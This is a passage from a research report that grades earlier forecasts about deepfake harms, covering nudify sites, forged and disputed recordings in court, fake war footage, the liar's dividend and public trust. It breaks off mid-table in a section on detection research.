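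Pressure on the businesses behind the tools has had some effect. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, and about ten later went offline or became unavailable in California. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. But Indicator found its 85 nudify sites that summer, so users still had many alternatives.

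### Grades

The forecasters gave no deadlines, so these grades use December 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | Mostly women, including private individuals | Mostly women and girls, many of them at school | Borne out |
| By whom? | Acquaintances, rivals and blackmailers | All three, with many teenage classmates | Borne out |
| In what medium? | Mainly face-swapped video | Mainly still pictures from nudify apps, with more video since 2025 | Borne out in another form |
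| At what scale? | Deeptrace: nudify software will keep spreading | Millions of visitors a month; an estimated 1.2 million child victims a year in 11 countries | Borne out |
| Extortion | Blackmailers might use fakes | Documented cases, but no reliable total | Cannot be graded for size |

These forecasts were more accurate than the election forecasts, partly because the forecasters were describing something they could already see. Lyu underestimated the damage in saying that face swaps limited it. Commentators of the period generally underestimated it too, treating sexual abuse as the starting point for deepfakes and expecting the most harm in politics.

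The focus on video made still pictures easy to overlook, though they are quicker to make and can humiliate someone just as badly. DeepNude had shown this by the summer of 2019, but Deeptrace's headline figures counted only videos.

The most serious omission was abuse among schoolchildren. Cole mentioned classmates in January 2018, and Chesney and Citron quoted a man who had made a deepfake of a girl he knew from high school, but none of them predicted that children would do this to each other in large numbers. *Deep Fakes* proposes remedies including lawsuits, criminal charges and regulation by government agencies, which are hard to use against a 13-year-old who thinks he is playing a joke.

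## Courts: forged recordings offered as evidence

Fake recordings should be hard to pass off in court, because the other side usually sees a recording before trial, has good reason to challenge it, and can question under oath whoever produced it. Courts also dealt with forged letters and doctored photographs long before deepfakes. Forecasts about deepfakes in court were therefore partly forecasts about how well existing safeguards would work against them.

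### What the forecasters expected

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues noted that a video of a crime could persuade people even when it came from an untrustworthy source. They thought AI forgeries might challenge this habit of "seeing is believing" and make it easier for people to deny what they had done. Marie-Helen Maras and Alex Alexandrou, writing in the *International Journal of Evidence & Proof* in 2019, argued that courts could no longer assume a video was genuine and would need better ways to authenticate it.

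Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford was more optimistic in a 2020 law review article, *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*. She expected people to offer fakes as evidence and to call real recordings fake, but thought courts could handle both under existing rules because they had so much experience with forgery. She also expected disputes to take more time, money and expert testimony, and worried that jurors might demand extra proof before trusting a genuine video.

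None of them gave a date or a number for courts. Between them they made three predictions that need separate grades:

- Courts would admit forged recordings as genuine.
- Litigants would dismiss genuine recordings as fake.
- It would cost more to prove that a recording is genuine.

### How a recording gets into evidence

In a US federal court, whoever offers a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for this. It is enough that a reasonable jury could find the recording authentic, as Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* explains, even if the judge doesn't believe it is genuine. The jury then hears the recording and decides how much weight to give it. Most states have similar rules.

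According to the National Law Review, a party can usually meet the standard with a witness who has relevant knowledge, a comparison with something known to be authentic, or distinctive features of the recording. Rebecca Delfino (2025), a law professor, told the federal rule-makers that witness testimony and checks on metadata (a file's embedded record of when and how it was made) may not be enough to catch AI fakes.

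The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes a recent Virginia case, *Burnley v. Valentin*, in which the parties disagreed about whether a recorded phone call was a deepfake of the defendant. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording as authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. But people would also recognise the voice in a good clone.

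Suppose a witness would recognise the speaker in 95% of genuine recordings and in 80% of clones. If the recording was equally likely to be real or fake before the witness spoke, the probability that it is real afterwards is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

so the testimony has barely helped. The 80% is what Barrington and colleagues found when strangers compared a clone with a real voice. The 95% is made up for the example, and a close relative might be much harder to fool.

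A court can also accept a fake recording because nobody objects to it, or because the hearing is urgent and only one side is there. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could cheaply clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. He was sure a judge would sign a restraining order against him.

### Forgeries that courts caught

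One of the first cases to alarm lawyers was a British custody dispute that became public in early 2020. The mother produced a recording in which the father seemed to threaten her. His lawyer, Byron James, said that he obtained the original file and found that somebody had edited the recording to add words the father never spoke. He said the mother had used ordinary software and online tutorials, so the recording may have been a conventional edit rather than a deepfake. The main evidence for what happened is James's account, because British family courts usually sit in private.

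*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, is much better documented. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs had no lawyer and wanted the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another video of Haas and concluded that AI had made both. The figure spoke in a monotone, didn't pause where a person normally would, and moved its mouth out of step with the words. Another exhibit, a doorbell-camera photograph, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

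The plaintiffs tried to blame Haas. Kolakowski pointed out that one video's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus, while Apple's own AI features needed an iPhone 15 Pro, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she dismissed the lawsuit in September 2025 to punish the plaintiffs and refused to reconsider in November.

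The case is good evidence that people will try to pass off deepfakes in court, but weak evidence that courts can catch them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence committee, called the recording "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that she lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

A third case shows that a forgery can do serious harm without any judge ruling on it. An informant in Texas gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, so a search of its file for a ruling on forged evidence would have found nothing. The falsehood came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The Advisory Committee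 on Evidence Rules doesn't say how the informant made the evidence, so it may not have been a deepfake.

Forecasters had worried about judges and jurors being deceived, but an openly synthetic recording can also affect a decision. When Gabriel Horcasitas was sentenced for manslaughter in Arizona, the victim's sister played a video in which an AI version of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, introduced itself as AI and talked about forgiveness. The judge gave Horcasitas ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video, which the appeals court found unreliable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The court thought the video carried "undue emotional weight", Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

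### Genuine recordings that people called fake

Claims that a real recording might be a deepfake have been more common in court than actual deepfakes. At least two people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, tried some version of this argument about videos of the riot. The argument failed, and courts convicted Reffitt in 2022 and Doolin in 2023.

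The best-known example is *Huang v. Tesla*. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot on, and his family sued. They wanted to use as evidence a recording from a 2016 conference, in which Elon Musk said two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recording was genuine, and argued that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said on record. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements. Tesla settled the case a year later.

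Judges have mostly been just as unreceptive since to claims that recordings are deepfakes. In *State v. Amyda*, a sexual abuse case in Iowa, the defendant said that a video of the crime might be a deepfake. The appeals court ruled in 2026 that the trial judge was right to admit the video, because the defendant had no evidence for his theory and nothing about the video suggested that AI had made it. The defendant was still able to tell the jury that the video was fake.

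In February 2026, New York's highest court decided *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case involving videos that seemed to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture and other details matched the real room, which would once have helped to authenticate the videos. The judges did not find that the videos were fake, but ruled four to three that the matching details were not enough to authenticate them. They noted that forgers build on real details and that someone who had held the videos was good with technology.

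The dissenting judges thought that anybody could now keep out a genuine video by saying "deepfake", unless the other side paid for an expert. Judge Madeline Singas called the claim in this case "patently baseless". She also cited a 2024 Maryland decision that a party offering a video doesn't have to rule out every way it could be false. If the dissenters are right about the videos, the fear of deepfakes kept strong evidence of child abuse out of court.

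### How often it happens

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the US federal courts, asked federal trial judges whether anyone in their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 929 who answered this question, 15 (1.6%) said yes. Over 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

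Even these numbers include some doubtful cases. Only four of the judges gave enough detail to identify the case, and one of those disputes was about whether a lawyer could show the jury a zoomed-in clip. But the survey left out state courts, which handle most family disputes, evictions and restraining orders. *Mendones*, *Amyda* and *Matter of M.S.* were all state cases. Fewer than half of the judges replied, and those who had seen a deepfake dispute may have been more willing to reply.

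The survey also asked about challenged exhibits, so it can't count forged ones that nobody challenged. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she thought AI-made evidence was much more common than public reports suggested, and that she knew of nowhere for courts to report it.

### What it costs to answer a claim of forgery

It can take days to answer an accusation of forgery made in a single sentence. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a Las Vegas casino after a scuffle with its security staff claimed that somebody had inserted fake speech into the footage. His evidence was a jolt in the video lasting about two and a half seconds. In response, the casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the police supplied a sworn statement. The judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

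Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, wrote in Forbes in 2026 that the most dependable way to authenticate a recording is to examine the phone or camera that made it. A real photograph is stored among thousands of others, with matching timestamps, location data and system logs, and a forger would also have to fake all of these. This method can still fail, because someone can use a real phone to photograph an AI image on a screen.

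CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* argues that courts would become extremely slow if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed an investigation like this, and that people who can't afford experts would suffer most. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but few litigants have raised deepfake claims in federal court, so the total burden there is probably still small.

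### Whether to change the rules

American rule-makers have been working on two proposals that people often confuse. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence openly identified as AI output, such as a program's assessment of whether two works of art are similar, and not forgeries. It would hold such evidence to the standards for expert testimony even when no expert witness presents it.

Under draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, anyone challenging a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. Pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough. If the challenger produced that evidence, the party offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. That is a higher standard than Rule 901 sets now, and according to the note attached to the draft, testimony from a witness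 who recognises the recording would not ordinarily meet it.

Capra gave the committee several reasons to publish the draft for comment in spring 2026. Deepfake claims had begun to appear in reported cases, and the New York decision suggested that some judges needed guidance. He also thought judges would be better than jurors at spotting fakes. Rule-making is slow, so a rule published that spring could not have taken effect before December 2028. The committee could withdraw it if the problem did not grow.

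The law professor Ed Cheng disagreed. He argued that if forgeries become common, jurors will stop trusting a recording just because it is a recording and will look instead at who is presenting it, as they do with other evidence. Capra replied that fakes could deceive jurors for a long time before this happened.

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 that a deepfake amendment was not warranted "at least for now". Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that courts had seen few examples, and cited the 15 judges in the survey. The committee kept the draft so that it could act faster if things changed. It also put off Rule 707, which it had published for comment and then revised.

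A similar decision had already caused a delay in 2024. Afterwards, the retired judge Paul Grimm, who had co-written an early version of Rule 901(c), said some change was necessary because so many people could now make convincing fakes, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

The committee was right to look at the number of challenges, because Rule 901(c) would apply only after somebody had challenged a recording and would do nothing about a forgery that nobody suspected. Capra's memo also describes no case in which a challenger brought solid evidence of a deepfake and the judge let the jury see the recording anyway, the problem the higher standard is meant to solve.

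The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI*, 2026). Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

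Canada chose non-binding guidance over new rules. On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence that includes checklists for suspected AI fakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) writes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance advises judges to apply existing law and to decide a deepfake claim on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology exists. One example in the guidance is *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Most American judges have done much the same without Rule 901(c).

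### How the predictions did

The prediction that courts would admit forged recordings cannot be graded. People have offered them as evidence, but a forgery that fooled everyone would look like any other exhibit in the court's files. Any estimate of how many got through depends on the share that courts catch. Five known forgeries would imply about five undetected ones if courts catch half, and about 495 if they catch one in a hundred. *Mendones* doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because its fake was so crude that it would probably have failed in any court.

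As predicted, litigants have called genuine recordings fake. They did so within the five years covered by Brundage and colleagues' predictions, since Reffitt's case ended in 2022. The argument is still rare in federal courts and usually fails there.

Authentication has clearly become more expensive in a few cases, such as *DeMissie*. Nobody has measured the cost across the courts, and lawyers may be paying for extra checks that never lead to a dispute, so the general prediction cannot be graded either.

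Pfefferkorn's view that the existing rules would be adequate has held up fairly well, with *Matter of M.S.* as the main exception. But most parties who have challenged recordings so far had little or no evidence, so their claims were easy to reject. The rules will face a harder test when a fake is convincing, a sincere witness vouches for it, and the opposing party can't afford an expert.

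## Evidence outside court: conflict footage and real recordings dismissed as fake

Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to do serious damage in wars and emergencies, because people may have to act quickly on footage that nobody has had to vouch for. Someone who sees a missile strike on their phone may have minutes to decide whether to flee, whereas a judge can spend weeks deciding whether to believe a recording. Chesney and Citron also expected guilty people to escape blame by calling real recordings fake, and feared that the public would trust all recordings less.

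### The scenarios of war and panic

*Deep Fakes* described hypothetical fake videos of soldiers murdering civilians, an Israeli official saying something so inflammatory that it caused riots in neighbouring countries, and emergency officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles. The missile scenario had a recent precedent, because in January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency had mistakenly warned the public of an incoming missile. According to the paper, a diplomatic forgery wouldn't have to fool an intelligence agency to do damage. If it enraged the public during a summit, a government might have to give up a deal it still wanted.

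They wrote that most of these "could" happen, but they also forecast that deepfakes were "certain to be used" to make claims about civilian casualties more credible, and that deepfakes "will also disrupt diplomatic relations". They gave no date for either forecast.

### Zelensky, the Pentagon and a railway bridge

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. His head was too big and his accent was strange, and Facebook and YouTube quickly removed the clip, according to The Atlantic's *We Haven't Seen the Worst of Fake News* (2022). Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) describes the fakes of Zelensky and Vladimir Putin as too crude to look like serious attempts at misinformation.

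There is no record of any Ukrainian unit surrendering because of the video. Its poor quality made it less convincing, but the Ukrainian government had also warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake of this kind, and Zelensky posted a genuine reply the same day. A better fake might have fooled more people for an hour or two, but soldiers would probably still have checked with their commanders before surrendering.

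A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon fooled some people and briefly lowered American share prices in May 2023. Rice's *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media* takes the dip as evidence that even crude synthetic media can have real consequences. But the dip was tiny, and the rumour was unusually easy to check because anyone near the building could see there was no fire.

A less famous picture caused more practical disruption. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, somebody posted an image, apparently made with AI, of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The BBC reported that Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it checked the bridge, and that 32 services ran late. A railway has to stop its trains even if it thinks a collapse is unlikely, so a fake can harm even people who doubt it.

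### The wars of 2025 and 2026

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake fooled professional journalists. On 8 May, the day after India launched missile strikes, a video spread on X and WhatsApp in which the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference in December 2024 and concluded that the audio was probably AI-generated. By then, several news outlets had reported the supposed admission. They later deleted their stories.

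In August, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistani users spread a similar fake in which India's army chief seemed to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers. Nobody has shown that either video affected the fighting. Both gave viewers welcome news about a battle that was already under way or over, which is good for morale but unlikely to change military plans.

Platforms did little to slow such claims. *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels in what experts call deliberate 'informational warfare'* reports that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, examined 427 of the most worrying posts on X about the conflict. Some had almost 10 million views, and only 73 (17%) carried a warning. The posts contained falsehoods of every kind, so the figure shows how easily a deepfake could have spread but doesn't measure how many deepfakes did.

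In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. During the attack, a video of the prison gate exploding spread online, and news organisations republished it. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab later concluded that the video was probably made with AI and came from a network of fake accounts trying to bring down the Iranian government. People who believed the video were right that the prison had been bombed, even though the footage was probably fake. Many detectors could not have helped them, because developers built those tools to analyse faces and they work badly on explosions and fires (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*).

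The largest wave came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-made videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. TechBriefly (2026) describes one video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that appeared in more than 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views, and another that showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire at a time when residents feared real attacks. ABC 17 News describes a fake of captured American special forces at gunpoint, and a montage of exploding Iranian bases in which three clips appeared to be AI-generated and one was real but a year old.

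Most of these fakes showed invented events rather than deepfakes of real people, but they are close to what Chesney and Citron predicted. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) reports a fake picture of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school, which is almost exactly what they forecast about civilian casualties.

It is much harder to say who believed them. View counts include repeat views, people who scrolled past, and people who knew a clip was fake. Many of the makers didn't need anyone to believe them for long. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* (Ward, 2026) explains that some were individuals seeking revenue from views, while others were promoting a government's account of the war. Creators paid by the view had earned their money once people watched the clip. By November 2026 such fakes were routine. When an AI video appeared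 to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge after a Ukrainian drone attack on 16 November, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) exposed it the same day.

The best evidence about what people believe comes from Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, sorted 106 of the most-liked replies and found that 82% distrusted the post and 9% trusted it, but only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. People more often attacked the presenter or defended the army, and some accepted the recording as real but thought al-Burhan's orders made military sense. The army's defenders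 might have believed a fake recording of the other side's commander.

### Riots and broken diplomacy

The fake that came closest to causing a riot was probably an audio clip from November 2023, in which the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to belittle Armistice Day. It spread among far-right groups before a tense weekend of marches, and Khan later said it had almost led to serious disorder. Riots broke out in England the following summer, after the murder of three girls in Southport, but the falsehood that helped to start them was a made-up name for the attacker, which spread as plain text.

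Impostors have also approached politicians. In the summer of 2022, somebody posing as the mayor of Kyiv held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. The Atlantic called this a deepfake, but German journalists traced the pictures to a genuine interview, so the video may have been a cheap fake. In June 2025, someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, by then US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts had failed.

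Chesney and Citron's best example of a forgery that damaged diplomacy didn't involve video either. They suggested that hackers had helped cause the 2017 crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar by planting invented quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site.

Their forecast that deepfakes would support false claims in wartime has no deadline, so strictly it cannot be graded, but deepfakes had been used this way by 2024, and such use was common by 2026. The forecast about diplomacy had not come true by December 2026. A break between two governments over a deepfake would have left plenty of evidence, and there is none. The same is true of a deadly riot or a mass panic, though Chesney and Citron said only that those could happen.

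### Why a false denial might work

The liar's dividend is the benefit of dismissing a genuine recording as fake, and it depends on an audience that knows about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron wrote that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers", because a warning to doubt recordings also applies to real ones.

Suppose that a fraction f of damaging recordings are fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it, and that a fraction d of the people in genuine recordings falsely deny theirs. After a denial, the probability that the recording is genuine is

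(1 − f)d / [(1 − f)d + f]

If one guilty person in five lies (d = 0.2) and one recording in 100 is fake, a denied recording is still 95% likely to be genuine. If one recording in five is fake, the figure drops to 44%. Persuading people that fakes are everywhere therefore helps liars, even if the number of fakes hasn't changed. But if one recording in five is fake and all guilty people deny their recordings (d = 1), the figure rises to 80%, so false denials should become less effective as more people use them. These numbers are illustrative, and few people reason this dispassionately about a politician they like.

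### Testing the liar's dividend

The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials work in five survey experiments on 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants read about the scandal and others watched it on video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply from the politician, while a control group saw no reply. In one version the politician claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed opponents for spreading lies.

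When the politician was responding to a written report, both replies raised support for them by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the replies cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. The denials also worked better than an apology.

The two replies mostly failed against video. Two of the experiments tested both replies on video, and only one of the four combinations had a significant effect, when politicians blamed their opponents just after the 2022 elections. This fits poorly with Chesney and Citron's theory, which was about recordings. A politician who denies a written report is using the older tactic of crying "fake news", which doesn't depend on deepfakes.

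The video result may be out of date. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% by the second of those experiments, and convincing video generators came later. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with 182 German-speaking participants. They watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with the claim that the speaker was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first politician scored 4.39 after the false statement and 2.97 after the apology. The second scored 4.07 after the false statement and 3.01 after the apology.

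These differences are large, but the experiment had no group that saw the video without a reply. The lie may have helped, or the apology may have hurt by confirming that the politician was drunk. The second explanation probably matters more, since greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The participants also knew nothing about either politician, so they had little else to judge them by.

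One result suggests that people already had doubts. Even after reading an apology in which the politician admitted that the first video was real, participants rated it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided about whether someone had manipulated it. The study may have caused some of this doubt by giving them a definition of deepfakes before asking.

### Real recordings that people called fake

The most famous early example comes from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year his government released a video address in which he looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some of his opponents said it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours. Later forensic tests of the video found no sign of manipulation.

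The common claim that a deepfake rumour caused the coup is too strong. The soldiers said the speech had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and a genuine video of a sick man would support that complaint just as well. The case is also an odd example of a liar's dividend, because nobody was escaping blame for anything on the recording, and it was Bongo's opponents who stood to gain.

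The same thing has happened to other leaders who needed to prove that they were alive. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. Mohamed cites a survey in which 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour thought it was fake or weren't sure. In March 2026, posts on social media claimed that an "AI video" proved that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating.

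Politicians who used the tactic to protect themselves have been less successful. In April 2023 somebody leaked two audio clips in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were fabricated. The magazine Rest of World had them tested by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service the human-rights group WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. Its experts disagreed about the first clip but judged the second authentic. By then Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry, though he stayed in the government.

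In Sudan in July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a leaked conversation in which he and others made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution. Mohamed found that 91% of 105 popular replies rejected his claim and 2% accepted it. Many people said that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, the local slang or the moments when two voices overlapped. This argument relied on the limits of the technology in 2023 and would be much weaker now.

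Governments have since also taken to calling recordings fake. In September 2025, after the United States released footage of its attack on a boat that it said was carrying drugs, Venezuela's communications minister said that the video looked AI-generated. Reuters found no sign of manipulation in its first checks. The same month, Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had reportedly confirmed that it was real. In October he said the same of Ronald Reagan's voice in an advertisement by the government of Ontario, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake Incident Database*. The ad used Reagan's real voice but rearranged parts of his speech.

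None of these denials clearly worked, but successful ones would be hard to find, because if a politician persuades everyone that a genuine recording is fake, it will be listed as a fake in the public record. A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about war-crimes trials, where an unsupported claim of fabrication can delay proceedings and force expensive disputes between experts.

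The only useful proportion comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force: in about a third of the cases it has analysed, people had falsely labelled authentic media as AI-generated (WITNESS, 2026). Journalists send the service only the clips they can't resolve themselves, so this proportion can't be applied to all suspicious clips. Some of the people who mislabelled media were mistaken rather than lying. In one case, a detection tool wrongly flagged a video of Georgian protesters because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it.

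Wojciak and anlen, who both work for WITNESS, think false claims of AI manipulation are increasing even faster than AI manipulation itself, but they give no figures. They say such claims are hard to answer because one clear flaw is enough to prove a recording fake, but an analyst has to rule out every kind of manipulation to show that it is genuine. For a disputed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, this required a native Spanish-speaking linguist to study the rhythm and grammar of his speech.

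Chesney and Citron correctly predicted that people would denounce real recordings as deepfakes. They gave no date, but it was happening in Gabon by 2019, and in 2020 a Republican candidate for Congress promoted a theory that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. They also claimed that liars would become more credible as the public learned about deepfakes. It is too early to judge that claim, because experiments using video have produced conflicting results and nobody has repeated the American ones with people familiar with the generators of 2026.

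### Whether trust collapsed

Aviv Ovadya warned of an "infocalypse" in which people would stop trying to find out what was true, which he called reality apathy. Chesney and Citron wrote that deepfakes "will erode trust" in a wide range of institutions and that authoritarian leaders would benefit.

Trust in the American news media has fallen. Gallup found that 45% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in newspapers, television and radio in 2018, 34% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. But the figure was only 32% in 2016, before anyone had used the word "deepfake", so most of the fall since 2018 reversed a short recovery. Trust in other countries has changed less. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of dozens of countries found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time in 2023, 2024 and 2025, compared with 44% in 2018. If deepfakes were the main cause, trust would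 probably have kept falling in the years when they improved the most. These surveys also ask about news in general, and someone can distrust a newspaper's politics but believe its videos.

Experiments give better evidence that warnings can make people distrust real recordings. In 2022, the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes did not help them to spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to call real ones fake. Mohamed cites similar criticism that games teaching people to recognise disinformation make some players more suspicious of everything. People in Müller and Choong's listening tests also accepted fewer genuine voices than in 2021. Chesney and Citron predicted this distrust, but the experiments measured it minutes after a warning, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

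Falsely dismissing a real recording as fake doesn't seem to lower trust in the media by itself. Schiff and colleagues generally found no such effect, and neither did Grohmann and colleagues. In the German experiment, people who were more inclined to think the video was fake also trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and the distrust may have come first.

### Recordings or institutions

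Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russian influence operations at the US National Security Council, thinks the alarm about deepfakes misunderstands why people believe recordings. In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), he argues for strengthening the institutions that vouch for evidence rather than relying on digital defences. People have faked photographs, film and sound for as long as these have existed, yet the public still learned a great deal from them. On this view, people watching a video of a distant war have always relied on someone trustworthy to say where it came from, so better fakes change less than they seem to.

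Five years earlier, the philosopher Regina Rini had taken a different view. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) argues that recordings help make testimony reliable. A minister who describes a private meeting knows that somebody may have taped it, and so has a reason to tell the truth even if no tape exists. That reason gets weaker if the minister can dismiss any tape as a deepfake. Institutions can't easily replace this check, because journalists and investigators rely on what witnesses tell them.

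The Pentagon picture fits Wilde's argument, since the rumour ended once people checked it with sources they trusted. Jency Jacob of BOOM similarly told the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that the Indian authorities' quick release of images from the 2025 strikes had satisfied audiences at first, and they felt less need to invent their own. But news organisations also broadcast the fake of the Pakistani general. In Sudan, according to Mohamed, national television promoted a fake recording of Hemedti that its maker had openly described as AI-generated.

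In Tech Policy Press, John Wihbey agrees with Wilde that proof of authenticity is useless if people distrust the institutions that provide it, but he thinks those institutions are eroding. The clearest warning is Sudan, where detection tests supported the authenticity of the Hemedti videos, but almost half of those surveyed didn't accept them because they had nobody they trusted to vouch for the tests.

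The prediction that deepfakes would erode trust cannot be assessed, because trust in American news fell for several reasons and nobody has isolated the effect of deepfakes. The stronger prediction, that the public would stop believing what it sees, had not come true by December 2026. In the Utah experiment published that year, 59% of people who watched a deepfake thought it was real.

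## Why the forecasts erred, and whether other AI misuse forecasts erred the same way

The election warnings of 2016–2020 were mostly too strong, while those about fraud and sexual abuse were more accurate and sometimes too weak. If the errors had been random, the overestimates would probably not have clustered around politics. Most explanations for this are opinion, but one starts from a count of research papers.

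### What detection researchers worked on

Raza studied which threats the builders of deepfake detectors had prepared for. Her 40 keyword searches of OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, returned 13,159 records. She dropped those that were off topic, rarely cited or from dubious journals, then kept papers from major venues in machine learning, computer vision, signal processing and multimedia, plus preprints with at least five citations. That left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025.

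A program sorted them by title and abstract. Each category had a list of phrases worth one to four points, and a paper went wherever it scored highest. Surveys, watermarking papers and others with no particular threat in view made up 49 of the 438. The other 389 divided very unevenly:

| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 |
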